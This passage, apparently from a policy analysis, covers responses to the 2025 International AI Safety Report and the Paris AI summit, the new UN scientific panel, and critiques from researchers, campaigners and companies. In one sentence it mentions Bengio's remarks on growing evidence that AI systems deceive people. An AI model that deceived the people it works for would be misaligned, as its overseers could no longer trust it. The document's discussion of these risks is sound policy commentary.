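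That objection fits the report, which covers security problems such as AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks. Campos and Touzet took the refusal as a sign that the UK might be willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. Twycross, however, did not complain that the statement left out the report, which her government had commissioned. The British may also have wanted to stay close to Washington. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans refused to sign, the UK should strongly consider doing the same. The UK could have had both reasons, and no public evidence shows how much each counted.

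The American reasons are less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes wide speculation that the administration disliked the language about diversity and inclusivity. Vice-President JD Vance indicated its priorities more clearly in his speech to the plenary on 11 February, saying, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". He attacked burdensome regulation and offered the United States as the world's partner of choice in AI. According to Wildeford's summary, Vance also suspected that calls for safety rules mainly served large technology companies, and promised that AI would not replace human workers.

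Little of this concerns the report's findings. Vance rejected safety as the subject of the summit, so a statement that said more about the report would presumably have been harder for him to sign. The British asked for more on security, so it would have been difficult to write one text that satisfied both.

The refusals also divided the group of governments behind the report. Wildeford lists four more Bletchley signatories that did not sign the Paris statement: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Their absence is weak evidence of their view of the report, because they too declined to sign a text that did not mention it.

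### The UN scientific panel

In Paris, the signatories reaffirmed a commitment to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, separate from Bengio's project, and a Global Dialogue in which governments would discuss the panel's work. The commitment came from the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The signatories also promised to avoid duplication. This mattered to Bengio's project because it was looking for a permanent home, and the UK government had said in its notes to the launch announcement that talks under the Compact would help inform the choice.

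The UN General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and the Assembly's president launched the dialogue that September (Baerbock 2025, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). The panel's 40 experts convened in February 2026, according to The Stack, the same month the second International AI Safety Report came out. The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, published a preliminary report on 1 July.

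The new report resembles the old one in several ways. According to Mila, its experts come from 37 countries, serve in a personal capacity and make no policy recommendations, so that their work stays out of politics. One of their central findings is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. They leave out military uses and consider the evidence on the wider economy and the environment too uneven for firm conclusions. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the new report also assesses AI's opportunities. In an interview with UN News (2026), Bengio talked about growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, and Ressa about lies that spread on social media and threaten democracy. Of these two subjects, only Ressa's had appeared in the safety paragraph of the Paris statement.

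The UN is now the obvious candidate for a permanent home. Its panel has a mandate from the whole General Assembly, shares a Chair with the International AI Safety Report, and has a regular audience, since its next annual report will inform a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. But Mila didn't mention any plan to merge the two projects when it announced the preliminary report, and there are reasons to keep them separate. The International AI Safety Report covers a narrower subject in more depth, and its writers can publish updates between editions. Moving to the UN would also make it harder to bring back the United States, whose government rejects global governance of AI.

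Because Bengio leads both groups, they can divide the work for now. This makes a decision less urgent but leaves the International AI Safety Report dependent on its temporary British secretariat.

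## How researchers, AI companies and campaigners responded

Researchers, campaigners and executives published far more about the Paris summit, and whether governments neglected AI safety there, than about the report. Many of their statements from February 2025 do not mention the report. Only a handful of people discussed its contents in any detail, and two of them had helped to write it, so there is little published opinion on whether the report is sound.

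### Verdicts on the report itself

The fullest critique, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), came out on 5 February, a week after the report. It applied the principles of system safety, a branch of engineering concerned with accidents in systems that depend on software. Engineers in this field assess the safety of the whole system, including the people who use the software, their training and the rules they work under. Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, argues that it makes no sense to call an AI model safe in isolation.

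Dobbe found the opposite assumption in the report's glossary. It defines a system as one or more AI models plus components such as a user interface or content filters, which leaves out the user, and it defines safety largely as avoiding harmful outputs. He argued that policymakers who start from these definitions will look for technical fixes and overlook options such as training requirements, operating protocols and bans.

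He also thought the writers had confused safety with reliability. Making a model more reliable is not enough to make it safe, and sometimes not even necessary. Facial recognition can work perfectly and still do serious harm when somebody uses it against a minority. Weather models are sometimes wrong, but aircraft fly safely because crews have live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

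This argument is convincing for a hospital or an airline, which can design the setting in which its staff use AI, but less so for deliberate misuse. Nobody can impose operating protocols on a stranger who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. Safeguards in and around the model are among the few that a developer controls, so it made sense for the report to examine them closely. Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that safety-critical work may call for simpler models, but this does not settle what to do about the general-purpose models that people already use for everything else.

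Two of Dobbe's smaller complaints are harder to answer. The report does not explain how its list of risks was chosen or whether the list is meant to be complete. It also describes malfunctions as harms that users did not intend, although developers can foresee many of them and are better placed than users to prevent them. Dobbe was pleased that the report mentions system safety but regretted that the idea is missing from its "executive summary and recommendations", although the report has no recommendations.

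Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, one of the report's writers, assessed it that October in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). Bommasani called the report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but did not think its writers could also be expected to form a scientific consensus. IPCC authors meet repeatedly to argue out their differences, express the remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to likelihoods, and can attach dissenting comments, whereas Bengio's team mainly recorded the agreement and disagreement they found. Bommasani also pointed out that the team could cite work that had not been peer reviewed if they judged it original, influential and open about its methods and limitations. Readers have to trust that judgement, but a stricter rule would probably have excluded much of what companies publish about their own models,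 including OpenAI's tests of o1.

Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student at Princeton who led the section on open models, was more generous. Ali reports in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* that Kapoor thought the report showed a global consensus among experts with "wildly different opinions". Bommasani's description seems more accurate, since the contributors wrote that they still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major". Kapoor added that setting out the disagreements is useful because they often show where more research is needed.

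Kapoor was praising his own team's work, but he is not an alarmist. He co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI. He also partly sympathised with Vice-President Vance's speech in Paris, which he saw as a reaction against the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. But he warned that companies would take greater risks if governments openly disavowed safety.

### The safety advocates' case

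In a post quoted by Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, Bengio wrote that science shows major risks on a time horizon that requires leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". He did not name the report, and his post was a little firmer about timing than the report, whose experts disagreed on the question. A government can reasonably prepare for a danger that scientists cannot date, but the decision to do so is a judgement about caution rather than a scientific finding.

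Campaigners focused on the Paris statement. Davies reports in *'Devoid of any meaning'* that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, called it weak and said that the next summit "must reset the conversation". Before the summit started, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI had told Transformer that the leaked draft of the statement was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and senior adviser to the report, had called the draft's silence on catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

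Stephen Casper of MIT, another of the report's writers, compared the Paris AI summit with the 2015 Paris climate summit in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*. He asked readers to imagine that the climate summit's organisers had renamed it the "Energy Action Summit", invited fossil fuel companies, ignored the IPCC's reports and produced an agreement that did not mention climate change.

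The comparison works better for the procedure than for the science. In both cases, governments had commissioned a scientific assessment before they met. But by 2015 the IPCC could report overwhelming agreement that human activity was warming the planet, whereas Bengio's team found experts divided on whether loss of control was plausible. Delegates had also come to the climate summit to conclude a treaty, and nobody had planned one for AI.

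In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued that governments that demand very strong evidence before they regulate will systematically neglect certain risks. They noted that calls for more evidence had delayed regulation in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They wanted governments to begin with rules that help people identify and study the risks, and they listed 15 goals for such rules. The paper is not a reply to the report, but it proposes a response to the "evidence dilemma".

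Wildeford connected the report to the summit most directly. He called the report "well done" and France "dangerously wrong to dismiss it". He argued that evidence of risks to national security was growing, that methods for managing them were immature but could improve, and that there might be little time. In his view, companies could not decide alone what an acceptable future looks like, and each government had reasons to leave caution to the others. He thought summits existed to solve such problems, and that the French had wasted this one by ignoring the report.

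The weakest step in Wildeford's argument is his claim that time is short, since the report allows for slow progress as well as very fast progress. But he only needs fast progress to be plausible, because losing a year would do serious harm if it happened. Wildeford also welcomed the new investment in French AI and agreed with much of Vance's speech.

Giulia Torchio of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, took a similar position in milder language in *The Paris Summit* (2025). Torchio commended Macron for widening the agenda to subjects such as energy, but observed that the signatories had made no substantial commitments on safety "despite the publication" of the report. In New Zealand, Knott, a university lecturer, told a seminar that the report was meant to inform discussion in Paris, and wrote on a slide, "As we saw, that didn't happen!" (*A summary of what's in the 2025 International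 AI Safety Report*).

### Was "AI safety" the right subject?

People who were glad to see less talk of safety also called Paris a missed opportunity. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University argued that by not signing the Paris statement, Britain and the United States had missed a chance to end such talk. His title, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025), came from Tegmark's complaint that the summit "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley.

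MacCarthy objected to the phrase "AI safety" because it covered both human extinction and practical dangers, and he thought fears of extinction, which he considered far-fetched, distracted attention from the practical dangers. He argued that politicians had settled on this vague term after prominent researchers warned of extinction in 2023, because they did not want to endorse what looked like science fiction but did not dare to dismiss it. The practical dangers he listed included chemical and biological weapons made by non-experts, hacking, disinformation and bias, and he wanted government institutes to keep testing AI models for them. He was pleased when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute after the summit.

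MacCarthy does not discuss the report, which has a chapter on every danger in his list. Loss of control takes up about ten of its 95 pages on risks, slightly fewer than the environment, and the report is mostly about subjects such as fraud, privacy, jobs and copyright rather than extinction. His view does differ from the report's on loss of control, which he calls speculative. The report describes a range of expert opinion, including the view that even a modest likelihood warrants attention because the harm would be so severe, and MacCarthy gives no argument against that view.

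In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford ethicists Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the move away from "rhetoric" about existential threats towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. They still judged the summit a failure because the leading democracies had not agreed on a common approach to regulation.

The ethicists cited a book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to show what workers would need from AI policy. The book recommends stronger competition law, incentives for technology that makes workers more productive, and labour protections. Acemoglu was a senior adviser to the report, which has chapters on jobs and on market concentration. So the ethicists objected less to missing subjects than to treating those subjects as safety issues. They did not want safety to be the main principle of regulation, and their objection has some merit.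 If officials treat monopoly as a safety risk, they may ask only whether a single faulty system could bring down many banks at once, not whether a few companies should have so much power.

The ethicists also shared Vance's suspicion that large companies often call for safety rules to keep out competitors. Wildeford replied to Vance that the biggest technology companies generally lobby against regulation.

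The critics' description fits the second edition better than the first, because Bengio and colleagues limited the second to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. But dropping those risks in Paris did not obviously help people concerned about other risks. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London told Davies that the Paris statement did not adequately address "real-world risks and harms" either. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique liked the plan for an observatory on AI's energy use, but said that on fundamental rights the signatories had only promised to keep talking.

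Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and a member of the summit's steering committee, rejected the choice between the two camps. In her speech at Macron's dinner at the Élysée Palace on 10 February, *Three Fallacies*, she called the supposed trade-off between safety and progress "a false choice" (Nelson, 2025). She said aviation rules had produced safer aircraft and brought economies closer together. She did not mention the report. The threats she named were discrimination, insecurity and social division, so her emphasis was closer to the ethicists' than to Bengio's, but she never suggested that governments should worry less about safety.

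### Open models and "tools not rules"

A summary on the AI for Good website, which the UN's telecoms agency runs, contrasted the report with the summit. It came from OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, and is not the agency's own verdict. In OpenUK's *AI Action Summit / Sommet pour l'action sur l'IA AI Openness Report* (2025), chief executive Amanda Brock describes the safety report as "out of step" with the open-source solutions on show in Paris. One of these was ROOST, a project with the slogan "Tools not rules" and $30 million of initial funding to build safety software that anyone can use.

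OpenUK's complaint is almost the opposite of Dobbe's. Dobbe thought the report relied too heavily on technical tools, and its third part is mostly about ways to test, train and monitor models. Brock seems to have reacted more to Bengio's reputation or the report's length than to its contents. Elsewhere in the same publication, OpenUK summarises the chapter on open models fairly.

That chapter covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and weighs much the same benefits and dangers that Fu and Bengio debated in Paris. Free safety tools do not prevent misuse, because a criminal can leave them out.

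The writers suggest looking at marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or other technology. Kapoor illustrated the idea with a 2023 class at MIT, in which a language model gave information relevant to making a biological weapon. All of it was on Wikipedia, so the model had added little. The test is fair to open models, but the answer can change with every new release, and a result from 2023 is weak evidence about a model that can correct a user's mistakes in the laboratory.

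### What the companies said

Anthropic came closest to endorsing the report. In a statement after the summit, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited a scientific report by "nearly 100 leading global experts" without giving its title. He used it to urge governments to make companies' safety plans transparent and help measure dangers such as cyberattacks. The only risks he mentioned were catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and he left out the experts' disagreements. His first priority was that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. That does not come from the report, which had an adviser nominated by China.

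Other executives talked about the summit, and were mostly optimistic. Sundar Pichai of Google said "the biggest risk could be missing out", and OpenAI's Sam Altman told Axios that people were excited and thought they might be able to make the technology safe.

| Company | Listed as a reviewer of the report | Leaders' comments on the summit | Mentioned the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | A "missed opportunity" | Yes, without its title |
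| Google DeepMind | Yes | "Really useful discussions" | No |
| Meta | Yes | None known | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | None known | No |
| OpenAI | No | "Very different energy" from earlier summits | No |
| Mistral | No | People should adopt AI faster | No |

A company's silence does not mean that it rejected the report. Four of the six had reviewed a draft and could have raised any objections privately, and Microsoft co-hosted the meeting at which Bengio presented the report on 11 February. Meta and Microsoft also published safety frameworks, which set out how they would handle dangerous capabilities, in the run-up to the summit. Mistral had not produced the framework it promised in Seoul, as Wildeford complained, but this failure to keep a commitment does not show what it thought of the report.

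### Proposals for later summits

Most critics wanted to fix the summits. Amodei asked for the next one to prioritize security risks, economic disruption and the democracies' lead in AI. Torchio argued that Europe should stay involved because the summits were still the best hope for international coordination. Wildeford hoped for a change of course but expected India, the next host, to repeat France's mistakes.

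Connor Axiotes, a commentator, suggested in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that the national AI safety institutes hold their own conferences solely on safety, so that nobody would have to persuade each new host to care about it. The institutes have the technical staff for this, but they cannot commit their governments to anything, and presidents and prime ministers would be unlikely to attend.

Bommasani proposed giving the job of forming a consensus to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He considered the summits too political, pointing out that one American vice-president had spoken of "the full spectrum of AI risk" in 2023 and the next had dismissed the subject in 2025. Researchers would probably trust NeurIPS more than a summit, though Bommasani acknowledged that its heavy dependence on industry funding was a concern.

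Pouget, Dennis and colleagues made the case for a broader scientific process in August 2024, before the full report was published, in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They credited the British-led project with achieving a great deal quickly, but noted its narrow scope, limited set of participants and short mandate.

There is no clear sign that India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 gave advanced-AI risk a separate track or handed the subject to another forum. The UN did more to meet the demand for a dedicated process. It went ahead with its scientific panel, although Bommasani had doubted in 2025 that the panel would survive American opposition.
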